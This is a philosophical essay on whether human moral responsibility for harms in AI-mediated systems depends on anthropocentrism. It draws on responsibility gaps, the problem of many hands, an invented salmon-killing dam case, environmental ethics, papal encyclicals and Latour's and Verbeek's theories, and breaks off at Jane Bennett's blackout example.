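# Human moral responsibility in AI-mediated systems without anthropocentrism

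## Why responsibility and anthropocentrism conflict over AI

Companies and public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, which patient a doctor sees first and when a power station runs. An AI-mediated system is an arrangement of people, organisations and software in which the software shapes what happens. When such a system causes harm, law and policy usually require a human being to answer for it, because software cannot apologise, pay compensation or go to prison.

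That reply tends to be part of a larger programme, human-centred AI, which makes human needs, values and control the measure of good AI. Ryan (2025) reports in *We’re only human after all* that more than 1,600 academic texts use the approach and 27 universities have laboratories for it, and lists Microsoft, IBM, Google, the G7, the United Nations and the World Bank among its adopters.

The success of human-centredness in AI ethics is strange to anyone who comes from environmental philosophy. That field grew up largely in opposition to anthropocentrism, the view that only human interests matter morally in themselves, or that they always come first. Fiorella Battaglia points out in *A Tale of Two Anthropocentric Abstractions* (2026) that AI ethics and environmental ethics developed mostly in isolation from each other. AI ethics embraced human-centredness, while environmental ethics blamed it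 for the ecological crisis. The two fields have begun to engage with each other only in recent years, mainly because AI uses so much energy.

Ermelinda Rodilosso, a philosopher at the University of Rome Tor Vergata, described the dilemma in the journal *Topoi* in 2025. Abandoning human-centredness altogether would mean giving up any attempt at human control over new technologies, which she thinks is impractical now that AI plays such a large part in decisions about healthcare and defence. But accepting human-centredness uncritically also causes problems. Engineers who build only for human interests may overlook how their systems affect other animals and the biosphere. Definitions of "the human" have also seldom included everyone, and some can push women, Black people, queer people, disabled people and the poor to the margins. Writers on the subject have therefore often presented a choice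 between human-centred approaches that risk anthropocentrism and non-anthropocentric ones that risk losing human agency. Rodilosso rejects this choice by separating human-centredness from anthropocentrism.

Battaglia describes a similar dilemma. She argues that the European approach to AI ethics cannot separate people's control over their actions from a privileged moral status for people. Yet in her view, ethics loses its foundation if philosophers drop the idea that humans are the ones responsible for others.

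A firm can clearly please its customers and ruin a river. It is much less obvious that doubting human superiority would weaken human control over machines, since a person can care about the river and still control the machine. The strength of this second half of the dilemma depends on what one gives up along with anthropocentrism, and the word has at least three meanings.

### Three senses of anthropocentrism

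Normative anthropocentrism concerns whose interests count. Dzwonkowska (2018), in *Is Environmental Virtue Ethics Anthropocentric?*, calls it ethical anthropocentrism and defines it as the position that only humans have intrinsic value and so only humans have moral standing. Somebody who holds it can still object to a poisoned river, but only because people drink from it. Kant's view of animals has this shape. As Battaglia recounts it, he condemned cruelty to them because it threatens to degrade the character of the person who is cruel, and not because it wrongs the animal. (This is the sense that "anthropocentrism" carries from here on, unless another is named.)

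Ontological anthropocentrism is the claim that humans are separate from the rest of nature and above it. In 1967, the historian Lynn White traced it to the Christian story of humanity's dominion over other creatures. The philosopher David Gunkel places the break later, with Descartes, who set people apart from nature by dividing the world into thinking things and extended things. In *Anthropocentrism in the Anthropocene*, Willert and Knudsen leave superiority aside and ask only whether some abilities distinguish humans from other beings. They find the weak form of this claim trivial, since only humans write books or travel into space. The strong form is that all humans and no other beings have some special ability, and a single infant without that ability may be enough to refute it. They think traditional humanists meant a claim about typical members of the species.

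Epistemic anthropocentrism is the view that people can judge only from a human standpoint. Nobody knows what it is like to be a bat, and any theory of the value of bats comes from a human. Dzwonkowska considers this kind of anthropocentrism inescapable, and she is surely right.

Judging from a human standpoint is also harmless, because it does not determine what a person must value. A person can conclude from that standpoint that a bat's pain is bad for the bat. AI ethics therefore does not have to be human-centred just because humans write it. Anthropocentrism in the ontological sense does not settle what humans must value either. Dzwonkowska gives the example of the belief that humans are custodians of the Earth, which gives them a special place and still grants moral standing to what they look after. Willert and Knudsen's example is that perhaps only typical humans can do basic trigonometry,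 but this has no moral consequences unless moral status depends on trigonometry. Dzwonkowska complains that philosophers move too easily from one sense to another, and some seem to think that the other senses imply the ethical one.

### Moral agents and moral patients

Normative anthropocentrism covers two claims, because there are two ways to have moral status. A moral agent can act on moral reasons and answer for what it does; in Willert and Knudsen's terms, it is a fit target for praise and blame. A moral patient is a being whose interests count, so moral agents may fairly blame one another for ignoring them.

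An infant is a moral patient but not a moral agent. A baby isn't to blame for screaming through the night, but an adult who hears it and leaves it hungry is. On most views, a dog is also a patient and not an agent. One can therefore consistently hold that only humans are moral agents and that every animal able to feel is a moral patient. Willert and Knudsen give almost exactly this combination as an example of how claims about who is an agent can be separated from claims about who is a patient. The example shows that the combination is logically possible, not that anyone should accept it.

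Researchers also disagree about who counts as a moral agent. Some believe that certain social animals praise and blame each other, and Willert and Knudsen treat whether this makes them moral agents as an empirical question. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) assumes that AI systems lack the freedom and consciousness that moral agency requires. He calls them "a-responsible", meaning that they cannot be irresponsible either. He acknowledges that he assumes this to set the question aside and does not argue for it.

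*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating software as a person, warns that everyday phrases such as "the AI decided" make control appear to lie with the software. If lawmakers took such phrases literally, responsibility could move away from the organisations that design, deploy and govern the system.

### Kinds of responsibility

Like "anthropocentric", "responsible" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023) notes that responsibility overlaps with accountability, liability, blameworthiness and causality. An older entry there with the same title drew on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who distinguished the duties of a role, causing an event, liability, and the capacity to be responsible. For AI, it is useful to separate five things, and a road accident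 shows how they differ.

Suppose a driver skids on a patch of black ice that no forecast mentioned and knocks down a cyclist. She is causally responsible, as a falling branch could be. She hardly deserves blame, since she drove slowly and could not have known about the ice. But she still owes the cyclist an account of what happened, and it would be callous to drive off because she did nothing wrong. Answerability is this duty to give the people affected an explanation and justification of what happened, and it can hold without fault. Legal liability is separate, and depending on the country, her insurer may have to pay even if nobody was careless. She also has a forward-looking duty to prevent the next accident, which she probably shares with the council that salts the road.

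Coeckelbergh thinks that writers on AI have paid too much attention to the responsible agent and too little to the person affected, who may demand reasons. He considers this demand an important reason, perhaps the main one, for wanting AI whose workings people can explain. *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation* (Coeckelbergh and Loh, 2020) includes non-humans among those to whom one may be answerable. It is unclear how one can answer to a creature that cannot ask for reasons, and the same problem arises with human infants.

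### When blame fails

Of the five, blame has the strictest conditions. Coeckelbergh takes two of them from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. The person must have had enough control over the action, which includes not acting under force, and must have known what they were doing. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry counts freedom as a third condition, but the substance is the same.)

Computers can weaken both people's control over a decision and their knowledge of what it is based on. In several American states, judges consult software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A 2016 investigation that analysed the scores of 7,000 defendants found that judges did not fully understand how the software calculated them, partly because the method was a trade secret. Such a judge controls the sentence but knows little about one of its grounds. People can also have relevant knowledge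 and not use it. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Two nearby warships had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but their captains did not dispute the cruiser's identification because they supposed that its advanced defence system gave its crew information they lacked.

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines can remove the conditions for blame. If an ordinary machine works as the manual says, the operator is responsible for what happens. If it malfunctions, as when its brakes fail, the operator is excused and attention turns to the manufacturer. In either case, somebody could in principle have foreseen how the machine would behave. But a learning machine changes its behaviour as it runs. Matthias held that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict that behaviour,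 even in principle, so neither can fairly be held responsible for it. Society can either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, in which nobody seems fairly responsible for a harm because nobody had enough control or knowledge.

Matthias's inference from unpredictability to innocence is doubtful. The owner of a vicious dog cannot predict whom it will bite but knows that it bites, and the knowledge condition requires only awareness of the risk. Matthias's argument is stronger where a system learns a kind of behaviour that people did not expect, and stronger still where it acts too fast for people to control. Coeckelbergh's examples of such speed are high-frequency trading and missile defences that must fire before anyone could react. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that there are several responsibility gaps, which seems a better description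 than a single, all-encompassing gap.

An older difficulty, which arises even without machine learning, is what the political scientist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, it becomes hard to say who is responsible for what. The standard case in computing is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six cancer patients in the 1980s, three of whom died. The software had errors, the manufacturer tested it badly and exaggerated its reliability, the interface was poor, and nobody followed up the accident reports properly. One operator was so used to cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person, because any one of these failures alone might not have killed anyone.

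Coeckelbergh finds the same pattern in the March 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. He lists those who might be responsible as the software developers, the carmaker, Uber, the car's user, the pedestrian and the state as regulator. He adds that many things, as well as many people, can contribute to such a crash, since a faulty sensor can feed bad data to software that otherwise works, and that some of the parties have an interest in misdescribing what they did.

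A responsibility gap occurs when nobody had enough control or knowledge to be responsible. In the problem of many hands, which is easily confused with a gap, several people may have had a fair amount of both, and the difficulty is working out each person's share of the responsibility. Some philosophers therefore think that AI produces too many responsible people rather than too few.

### In the loop and on the loop

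Policymakers often respond to both problems with human oversight, in which a person supervises the system and has the power to correct or stop it. In its two main forms, a human in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect, and a human on the loop watches the system run and can intervene.

Each arrangement appears to give a person the control that blame requires, but whether it does depends on the details. The judge with the risk score is in the loop, and so has control but not much understanding. For the person on the loop, the main obstacle is time. Coeckelbergh gives the example of airliners, which fly on autopilot almost all the time and whose pilots cannot always intervene soon enough when something goes wrong, as in the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019. He asks whether it even makes sense to say that there should be a supervisor if that person cannot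 act in time. The theory of meaningful human control is an attempt to specify what more a person would need.

Neither role makes a person a critical moral agent, meaning someone inside the system who can question and refuse its outputs and aims, and answer for their part in it. Someone who clicks "accept" four hundred times a shift is in the loop but may not be able to do any of this.

### An invented case: the dam

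In this invented case, a utility owns a hydroelectric dam on a salmon river. Every afternoon an AI program, trained on years of weather, price and flow records, schedules how much water to release each hour that night. One autumn evening the schedule sets a large release until midnight and then a sharp cut. The river spreads over its gravel banks, then recedes. By dawn thousands of young fish lie dead in pools cut off from the main channel. The flow never fell below the legal minimum, and engineers find no fault in the program.

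Five parties contributed:

- The developer built the program and trained it on records that contained nothing about fish.
- The utility set its goal, which was to get the most valuable electricity from the available water.
- The regulator had approved the minimum flow.
- The grid company asked for extra power that evening.
- The shift operator looked at the schedule and accepted it.

Four of the five on the list are organisations. Coeckelbergh holds that an organisation's responsibility can still be traced to human beings, so each of the four involves more people. The operator is the only individual listed and the only one in the loop. She could have rejected the schedule, but her screen showed megawatts and the reservoir's level, not the gravel banks.

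Apart from the people downstream, the fish are the most plausible moral patients in the case. On an anthropocentric view, their deaths matter only insofar as they matter to people, so if no angler complains, there may be nothing to answer for. On a view that counts the fish for their own sake but treats the operator, the program, the turbines and the river as the same kind of contributor, the fish are victims but no one in particular is answerable for their deaths.

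## Does human responsibility depend on anthropocentrism?

Critics of human-centred AI mostly worry that harm to animals, such as the death of salmon, will not count morally, while its defenders worry that nobody will be responsible for that harm. Which beings matter morally is a separate question from who must answer for harming them, so it is possible to accept most of what the critics want and still hold people responsible.

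### The case against human-centred AI

The environmental complaint comes from *Bio-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Stellinga, Korenhof and Blok, three philosophers at Wageningen University. They accept that human-centred AI began as a decent reaction to an industry preoccupied with technology, but find it an odd slogan during a climate crisis that people caused by putting themselves at the centre. AI damages nature directly because it needs batteries, and mining lithium for them uses huge amounts of water and leaves a brine that does lasting harm to the local ecosystem. People also use AI to manage nature. For example, an underwater drone called COTSbot finds crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat the coral of the Great Barrier Reef, and kills them by injection.

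"Bio-centred AI" would take the biosphere, the ecosystems that support life on Earth, as the basis for moral decisions about building and using AI. Humans would be one centre of concern among several. Stellinga and colleagues also want engineers to learn from nature as well as extract things from it. Early neural networks drew on research into how frogs see, and later ones on research into cats. In their view, engineers took the technique but ignored that living things run on sunlight and decompose when they die.

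They object equally to "sustainable AI", because they think it treats the climate as a broken machine that people are entitled to fix. This seems too harsh, since a program that halves a data centre's electricity use helps the biosphere whatever its designer believes about mastery over nature.

Stellinga and colleagues argue against human exceptionalism, which they define as the belief that humans are unique and that their needs outrank those of any other creature. The climate crisis is evidence only against acting on the second part of that belief. Cyanobacteria once changed the atmosphere far more drastically than people have, but nobody could have asked them to stop. Asking people to stop, as Stellinga and colleagues do, makes sense only if people can do something that cyanobacteria cannot.

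They might reply that this contrasts an active humanity with a passive nature. They are right to reject that contrast, since plenty of organisms make things and reshape their surroundings. Beavers build dams, and those dams can block salmon too. But no one asks a beaver to justify its dam, because making something is different from being able to answer for it.

Other critics object to the word "human" itself. *Making sense of the 'Human' in human-centered AI* (2025) finds five features in how prominent texts picture the human: universalism, individualism, instrumentalism, psychologism and exceptionalism. Only exceptionalism obviously concerns other species, while the rest concern how the texts describe people. As a remedy, the paper draws on the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who thought of human existence as essentially political. Her point matters for responsibility because a lone operator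 may be unable to change the goal her employer gave the program, while operators, residents and officials acting together sometimes can.

Ryan read twenty texts on human-centred AI alongside *The Order of Things* by the philosopher Michel Foucault. Foucault argued that "the human", understood as a being that both studies and is studied, is an invention of roughly the last two centuries. Earlier people thought of themselves as mortals, serfs or subjects of an emperor, and the modern idea may disappear too. Ryan concludes that "the human" is a poor fixed point for a movement that also hopes to merge people with AI, because the merger would change what the word means. He worries that people who cannot or will not merge might come to count as less than human.

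Ryan is also puzzled that Ben Shneiderman, the computer scientist most closely associated with human-centred AI, calls it a second Copernican revolution, since Copernicus is famous for moving humanity away from the centre. It is unclear whose interests were at the centre of AI before the revolution, because nobody describes themselves as machine-centred.

The only one of Ryan's complaints that bears directly on responsibility is his doubt that more human control will make AI less biased. He may well be right, since a prejudiced supervisor can make a fair program worse, but a supervisor who does that is answerable for it.

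Anthropocentrism also raises the question of who counts as human. Drage writes in *Decoding digital prejudice* that the concept of the human has a history of being used to present some people's values as universal while excluding everyone else. Ryan gives extreme cases, such as the Nazis who called Jews rats and the Hutu killers in Rwanda who called Tutsis cockroaches. An ethic that protects only humans makes such insults useful because they put the victim outside its protection. Extending moral concern to animals takes away some of the insults' force, although there is no reason to think a better theory would have stopped the killers.

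Official documents do little to clarify whether human responsibility depends on anthropocentrism. *Anthropocentrism and environmental wellbeing in AI ethics standards*, a review of such documents, reports that they often invoke human-centredness without a clear common definition. Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, quotes a European Union text that attempts a definition, combining human values in the design and use of AI with fundamental rights and the idea that a human being "enjoys a unique and inalienable moral status". A reader could easily conclude from this that people must control AI because they outrank everything else.

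Guest thinks that AI is necessarily human-centred. She defines AI as any relationship in which a device appears to take over some human mental work, which includes using an abacus. She argues that modern AI hides the people whose work makes it function, including poorly paid workers who refine its output. One can reject this broad definition and still agree that removing humans from the centre of moral concern does not change their role in AI systems.

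### The separation argument

The argument that separates responsibility from anthropocentrism is short:

1. A being can be morally responsible for what it does if it has certain capacities, chiefly the capacity to recognise moral reasons and act on them.
2. Most adult humans have those capacities.
3. Most adult humans can therefore be responsible for what they do, including what they do with software.
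4. Nothing in steps 1 to 3 settles whose interests count, or how much.

Step 4 can be checked against the steps above it, which are consistent with both "salmon matter for their own sake" and "salmon matter only to anglers".

Human responsibility implies anthropocentrism only with an extra premise, for example that only beings able to bear duties have interests that count. Battaglia finds something like this in Kant, whose ethics she reads as limiting moral status to those who can both author universal moral laws and be subject to them. The premise is a problem even among humans, because it would exclude newborn babies, who cannot author a moral law. Some Kantians, notably Christine Korsgaard, have argued that Kantians can reject the premise and owe duties to animals directly.

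Defenders of human-centred AI sometimes seem to fear that people who stop believing in their own superiority also lose their responsibility. That would follow only from the strange premise that responsibility depends on superiority. A lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer is to blame because she was on duty, saw him and could swim, whether or not her life is worth more than his.

Environmental philosophers relied on this separation long before anyone applied it to AI. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), Tom Regan limited moral agency to beings that can apply impartial moral principles when deciding what to do and then act on their decision, but he did not require this of moral patients. His main argument for animal rights covered mammals at least a year old, which he thought had beliefs, desires, memories and some sense of their own future.

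Paul Taylor went much further in *Respect for Nature* (1986). He thought every living organism, trees included, has a good of its own, which people can promote or damage whether or not the organism feels anything. Yet his moral agents look almost the same as Regan's. They can judge what is right, deliberate, act on their judgement and answer to others when they fail.

Regan's argument leaves open whether a salmon has any moral claim, while Taylor's implies that both the salmon and the weeds on the riverbank have one. But both philosophers would look for whoever is responsible among the people who ran the dam. Since they disagree so widely about whose interests count, they would be unlikely to agree about who is responsible if the answer to one question determined the answer to the other.

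The argument shows only that humans can be morally responsible. Whether a given person is to blame for a given harm still depends on the conditions of control and knowledge. The argument also assumes that individual people have capacities of their own, which some theories of people and technology deny. It does not rank anyone's interests, so someone can accept all four steps and still choose to flood the gravel banks to keep a hospital supplied with power.

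### From privilege to burden

Rodilosso reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. She defends human-centredness only in the harmless, epistemic sense that people cannot help judging from a human standpoint. She hopes that distinguishing this view from anthropocentrism will help regulators keep people at the centre of their rules while engineers build technology to help all living beings flourish.

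This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that human-centredness must lead to anthropocentrism, but it cannot explain why humans should be responsible for AI. A toddler has a human standpoint and a bat has its own, yet neither should be held responsible for an AI system. Responsibility also depends on what the person who occupies the standpoint can do.

Battaglia fills this gap with a theory that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They hold that a responsible agent needs guidance control, which means that the process that produces the action must respond to reasons and be the agent's own.

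For Fischer and Ravizza, responding to reasons means that the person would recognise a sensible range of reasons to act differently, some of them moral, and would act on at least one such reason in some possible situation. Owning the process means, roughly, that she sees her choices as making a difference in the world and accepts that others may fairly praise or resent her for them. Someone whose arm jerks during a seizure fails the first condition, because no reason could have stopped the arm.

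Guidance control does not require that things could have turned out otherwise. Fischer and Ravizza imagine a learner driver who turns right in a car with dual controls. Had she tried anything else, her instructor would have used his controls to make the car turn right anyway. She could not have made the car go left, but she had guidance control of the turn because she steered the car for her own reasons. The example suits automation because people often work with systems that would have produced the same result without them. If such a person acts for her own reasons, the backup system does not excuse her.

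None of this depends on species. A dog responds to reasons of a sort, since it stops begging when begging never works, but as far as most people can tell, it does not respond to moral ones. If someone found a dog that did, the theory would have to include it. Battaglia calls the theory non-anthropocentric for this reason.

She contrasts it with the hierarchy she associates with the Renaissance philosopher Giovanni Pico della Mirandola, in which humans occupy a privileged place in the cosmos. Humans also stand out in Fischer and Ravizza's account, but because they bear the burden of responsibility. It does not follow that they deserve special privileges.

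Battaglia finds the same move in the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who treats human centrality as the responsibility of beings able to reflect on their surroundings and shape them. She contrasts him with J. Baird Callicott, an environmental philosopher who wants to remove humans from the centre altogether and treat nature as a moral community. Their disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Callicott is talking about what people should value, while Floridi is talking about the people who have to do that valuing and change their behaviour as a result.

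In addition to guidance control, Battaglia draws on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who in 1962 traced responsibility to the attitudes people take towards one another, such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness. Strawson contrasted these with a detached stance that treats someone as a case to manage. Battaglia suggests that, with enough reconstruction, animals, artificial agents and even ecosystems could take part in these relationships.

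This goes further than the argument needs to and risks weakening it. Resenting a river for flooding is a mistake, even when it comes from concern for rivers. People can have obligations to a being that can't be blamed, such as a baby. Her other suggestion, that people can direct these attitudes at themselves, is more useful. They can feel guilt or anger at their own failure to respect limits set by the environment. An engineer can feel guilty about the salmon, for example, because this guilt doesn't require the salmon to take part.

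### Stewardship and "situated anthropocentrism"

The idea that humans have a special responsibility for creatures that matter in their own right appeared in religion long before it appeared in AI ethics. In *Laudato si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment, Pope Francis criticised modern anthropocentrism (paragraphs 115 to 118). He blamed bad presentations of Christian teaching for a "Promethean vision of mastery over the world" and said that dominion properly means responsible stewardship. Many readers took this to mean that the Church had rejected anthropocentrism.

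In paragraph 118 of *Laudato si'*, Francis refused to replace a misguided anthropocentrism with "biocentrism", which he thought would only add another imbalance. He feared that people who see themselves as one being among others lose their sense of responsibility. He argued that they cannot be expected to feel responsible for the world unless their distinctive capacities of knowledge, will, freedom and responsibility are recognised. This was in effect an objection to bio-centred AI, made ten years before the Wageningen paper.

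Francis (2023) later wrote in *Laudate Deum* that human beings still have a unique and central value, but that only a "situated anthropocentrism" is now sustainable, because human life makes no sense and cannot last without other creatures (paragraph 67). He put the phrase in quotation marks and did not explain where it came from. Santa Clara University's *For Earth Week, A Close Reading of Two Papal Paragraphs* suggests that any ambiguity may have been deliberate, so that arguments about scripture would not distract from the environment. Sadowski and Kureethadam (2026), by contrast, treat both documents as one coherent framework that combines a relational view of human beings with responsibility between generations.

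Situated anthropocentrism clearly does not hold that only human interests matter in themselves, since *Laudato si'* says that other living beings have value of their own in God's eyes. It is less clear whether it puts human interests first in every conflict. Calling human value "central" suggests some priority, but Francis did not say how much damage to a river is acceptable for a given amount of electricity.

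Francis's warning about responsibility is a claim about motivation, while the separation argument is about logic, so both could be true. People who hear that they are just another animal may care less about what they do to the rest. If so, supporters of bio-centred AI have a practical problem that logic alone cannot solve. But Francis offered no psychological evidence for this, and Taylor, who denied that humans are superior to other living things, wrote a book about human duties towards them. Battaglia suspects the opposite, that anthropocentrism weakens the love, respect and awe that would move people to protect nature. In any case, one can recognise and value people's ability to take responsibility without ranking their interests above those of other living things.

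Religious stewardship has an advantage over secular versions because the steward looks after property for an owner who can hold her to account. A believer who drains the gravel banks has to explain herself to God even if no angler notices. Secular ethics has no such owner, which is one reason some countries have tried appointing people to speak for rivers and animals.

### Three objections

A sceptic may suspect that philosophers chose the capacities in step 1 by listing what adult humans are good at and then declaring that responsibility requires those qualities. Stellinga and colleagues make a similar complaint about intelligence. John McCarthy, who introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, described the aim as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent if a human did the same. That standard leaves out much intelligent behaviour in birds, fish and, more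 controversially, forests.

The concept of responsibility was modeled on humans, but a concept can apply well beyond the case that inspired it. The foot, for example, was originally a part of the body, yet it can measure a table. We hold someone responsible to get reasons from them and to change what they do next by giving them reasons in return. The capacities in step 1 are those this exchange requires. Intelligence can take many forms that don't enable a creature to take part in it.

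It is also not obvious that animals would benefit from a more generous rule. In 1386 a court in Falaise, Normandy, treated a sow as responsible for killing a child and had her executed. The objection does show that people may overlook moral agency in an unfamiliar form. Taylor allowed for this, and step 2 does too, since it claims the capacities only for most adult humans and leaves open who else has them.

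The more serious worry is about humans who lack the capacities that responsibility requires. Infants cannot recognise moral reasons, and neither can people with advanced dementia or some severe intellectual disabilities. A theory that grades beings by their capacities may sound like earlier rankings that were used to justify mistreating people.

Separating moral responsibility from moral status is most useful for protecting vulnerable humans. A man with dementia who breaks a neighbour's window is not to blame, but he keeps his full protection against cruelty or neglect, because that protection never depended on his ability to take the blame. The Kantian premise that only beings able to bear duties have moral status would put him in danger. The separation also deals with Ryan's worry about people who refuse to merge with AI, because going without a brain implant makes nobody's interests count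 for less.

That reply does not cover everybody on the list of the excluded. Women and colonised peoples had the capacities all along, and those in power denied it. A recognised moral agent has some authority as well as some liability, since people consult agents, let them sign contracts and listen to their objections. Wrongly judging that someone cannot reason therefore harms them even when their interests remain officially protected. The sensible response is to presume that adults have the capacities, and to conclude otherwise only on good evidence and only for a particular kind of decision. The data workers whom Guest describes face a related problem, since few people ask them what they think of the system even though nobody doubts that they can reason.

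Finally, engineers may one day build a system that recognises moral reasons, acts on them and accepts that others may hold it to account. Coeckelbergh set this possibility aside by assumption. The separation argument does not depend on that assumption, because such a system would qualify under step 1. For Battaglia, one advantage of guidance control is that it leaves room for artificial agents. Such a system could be hard to recognise, since a chatbot's ability to write a decent apology is poor evidence that reasons for regret would change what it does.

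If an AI system were a moral agent, the humans involved would mostly still be responsible for their own conduct. When a second surgeon joins an operation, the first still has a duty not to leave a sponge in the patient. But people do sometimes pass on blame when they delegate. A shopkeeper who carefully chooses a qualified accountant is not guilty of the accountant's fraud. Users of an AI system that was a moral agent might sometimes be in the shopkeeper's position, and its manufacturer would have an obvious interest in declaring it a moral agent as early as possible. A company that wants to use this excuse should have to show that its system has the capacities moral agency requires, and it would still have to answer for choosing to put the system in charge.

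Such a machine might also be a moral agent without being a moral patient (a being that others can wrong). Taylor did not expect this, since he assumed that every moral agent is also a patient. A system that could follow moral reasons but had no feelings and no good of its own would be the reverse of a baby, which is a patient but not an agent. People could then blame the system for its actions but would not need to protect it for its own sake.

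### Who answers for the fish

In the dam example, the separation argument allows us to hold both that the young salmon count morally and that people are responsible for them. Scientists still disagree about whether fish feel pain, though the evidence that they do has grown. On Taylor's view, the salmon would count either way, because stranding damages a salmon's good whether or not it feels pain.

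The scheduling program fails the test in step 1. It responded to prices, weather and flow, but its records contained no facts about fish, so no such fact could have changed its schedule. The river also fails, because it responds to the release of water but not to reasons. The remaining candidates for responsibility are the operator and the people at the developer, the utility, the regulator and the grid company.

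The operator had guidance control over what she did that afternoon. She accepted the schedule through her own ordinary judgement, and might well have refused it if her screen had shown the gravel banks drying out. Like the learner in the dual-control car, she would not escape responsibility just because somebody else stood ready to push the schedule through. If she has an excuse, it is that she did not know. That is a good excuse for her but a weaker one for the people who chose the program's goal and designed her screen, because fisheries biologists have known for decades that a sudden cut in flow can strand young salmon, and the utility could have asked one.

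Dropping anthropocentrism doesn't change who is on this list, but it does change what they have to justify. On the anthropocentric view, the managers need only explain why the release was worth the harm to anglers and others who care about the river. If the fish count for their own sake, the managers must also explain why the electricity was worth the harm to the fish.

If the utility follows the advice of Stellinga and colleagues and includes the salmon in the program's goal, somebody must decide how many megawatt-hours to give up for a thousand young fish, on an evening when the grid company may want the power for a hospital. Neither the fish nor the program can justify that number, so a named person should be responsible for it.

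## Theories in which people and technologies act together

The argument that separates human responsibility from anthropocentrism assumes that an individual adult has certain capacities independently of the machine. Many posthumanists doubt this. Posthumanism is a family of theories on which humans are neither separate from nor ranked above other beings and things. Several of the best-known posthumanists hold that people always act together with technologies. If they are right, "the operator accepted the schedule" may be nearly as misleading as "the AI decided".

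These theorists use the word "agency" much more loosely than moral philosophers do. Most of them say that anything that makes a difference to what happens has agency, even if it can't act on moral reasons. This looser use is harmless as long as it doesn't rule out the stricter one.

### Jobs handed to objects

The French sociologist Bruno Latour used the example of a door to make his case, first in *Mixing Humans with Non-Humans* (Latour and Johnson, 1988; "Johnson" was Latour's pseudonym) and then in an expanded version, *Where are the missing masses?* (Latour, 1992). A hinged door keeps the wind out as long as everyone shuts it behind them, but people forget. The owner can nag them, hire a porter, who costs money and may doze off, or fit a hydraulic door-closer. The door-closer does the porter's job, but it takes some strength to push against, so it keeps out small children and frail old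 people, whom a porter would have let in.

Actor-network theory, which Latour developed with Michel Callon, John Law and others from the early 1980s, generalises from cases like this. An actor, or "actant", is anything that changes what the others in a network do. Designers build a "script" into an object, meaning a plan for how people will behave around it. A speed bump, for example, does part of a traffic officer's work. Deborah Johnson and Jameson Wetmore, who reprinted Latour's essay, explain that actor-network theorists do not claim that machines think or decide as people do.

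*Do we really need a "Digital Humanism"?* (Buongiorno and Chiaramonte, 2024) retells a harder case, Latour's example of the gun. Latour rejected both the view that guns kill and the view that people kill and the gun is only a tool, because he thought both wrongly assumed that the person and the gun have fixed natures before they meet. A man who only wanted to hurt someone may want to kill once he is holding a gun, and this new goal belonged to neither the man nor the gun beforehand. Latour concluded that purposeful action is a property of institutions, not of objects or humans, and that the actants should share responsibility for it.

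Latour said little about how people and technologies should share responsibility. A man who picks up a gun can still explain why he did, even if the gun changed what he wanted. John Law was more careful. Barbetta's *Is My Car Evil?* quotes his 1992 warning that denying any fundamental difference between people and objects is "an analytical stance, not an ethical position". On this reading, actor-network theory guides what researchers examine and does not reduce anyone's responsibility. It may even increase it, because someone who fits a stiff door-closer at a clinic entrance is responsible for the patients it keeps out, even after he has gone home.

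### Choices that a scan creates

Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher of technology, studies how devices shape a decision before anyone makes it. His main example, in a 2008 article, is the obstetric ultrasound scan, which many parents think of as a first look at their baby. The picture shows the foetus as if it were not inside a woman, and often larger than its actual size. Doctors also use the scan to measure the thickness of a fold at the back of the foetus's neck, from which they estimate the chance of Down's syndrome.

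The foetus thus appears as a possible patient, and its parents have to make decisions. They can ask for amniocentesis, which is more conclusive than the scan but carries a small risk of miscarriage. If the result is bad, they must decide whether to continue the pregnancy. Parents who refuse the scan also make a choice, because they could have known. Before prenatal testing, nobody could ask parents to justify having a child with Down's syndrome.

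Verbeek calls this effect mediation, and concludes that moral agency is a hybrid of people and technology. The parents would not have faced this decision without the scanner, and the way it presents the foetus affects what they decide. Verbeek doesn't think the scanner has intentions of its own.

In Verbeek's account, people are still responsible for a good deal. In *Moralizing Technology* (2011), he drew on Foucault's late work to argue that freedom depends on how people relate to what influences them and does not require an absence of influence. A couple, for example, can find out beforehand what the scan measures and decide how much they want to know. Designers have a further responsibility because they write the scripts. Barbetta reports that Verbeek thinks designers should anticipate how their products will mediate people's actions and design them accordingly.

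Barbetta tests this idea on a crash in January 2018, when a car on autopilot drove at about 100 kilometres an hour into a fire engine parked on a Californian motorway, although the driver had a clear view and working brakes. Nobody was hurt. The autopilot had turned him from a driver into a monitor, and people who only monitor a system tend to stop paying attention. A few months later the manufacturer made the car remind drivers much more often to hold the wheel. Its chief executive had openly described the dilemma that people won't use the system if it is too annoying.

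Barbetta thinks it would be inaccurate to blame the designers, because that ignores the driver and the company the designers worked in. He is right that designers seldom choose the aims of a product. But the question of blame then applies to the people who do choose them. Here the chief executive had already given his reason for the trade-off, so one can ask him whether it was a good one.

### A blackout with many causes

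The political theorist Jane Bennett goes further than Latour or Verbeek. The main example in the second chapter of her *Vibrant Matter* (2010) is the power cut of 14 August 2003, which left 50 million people in the United States and Canada without electricity.

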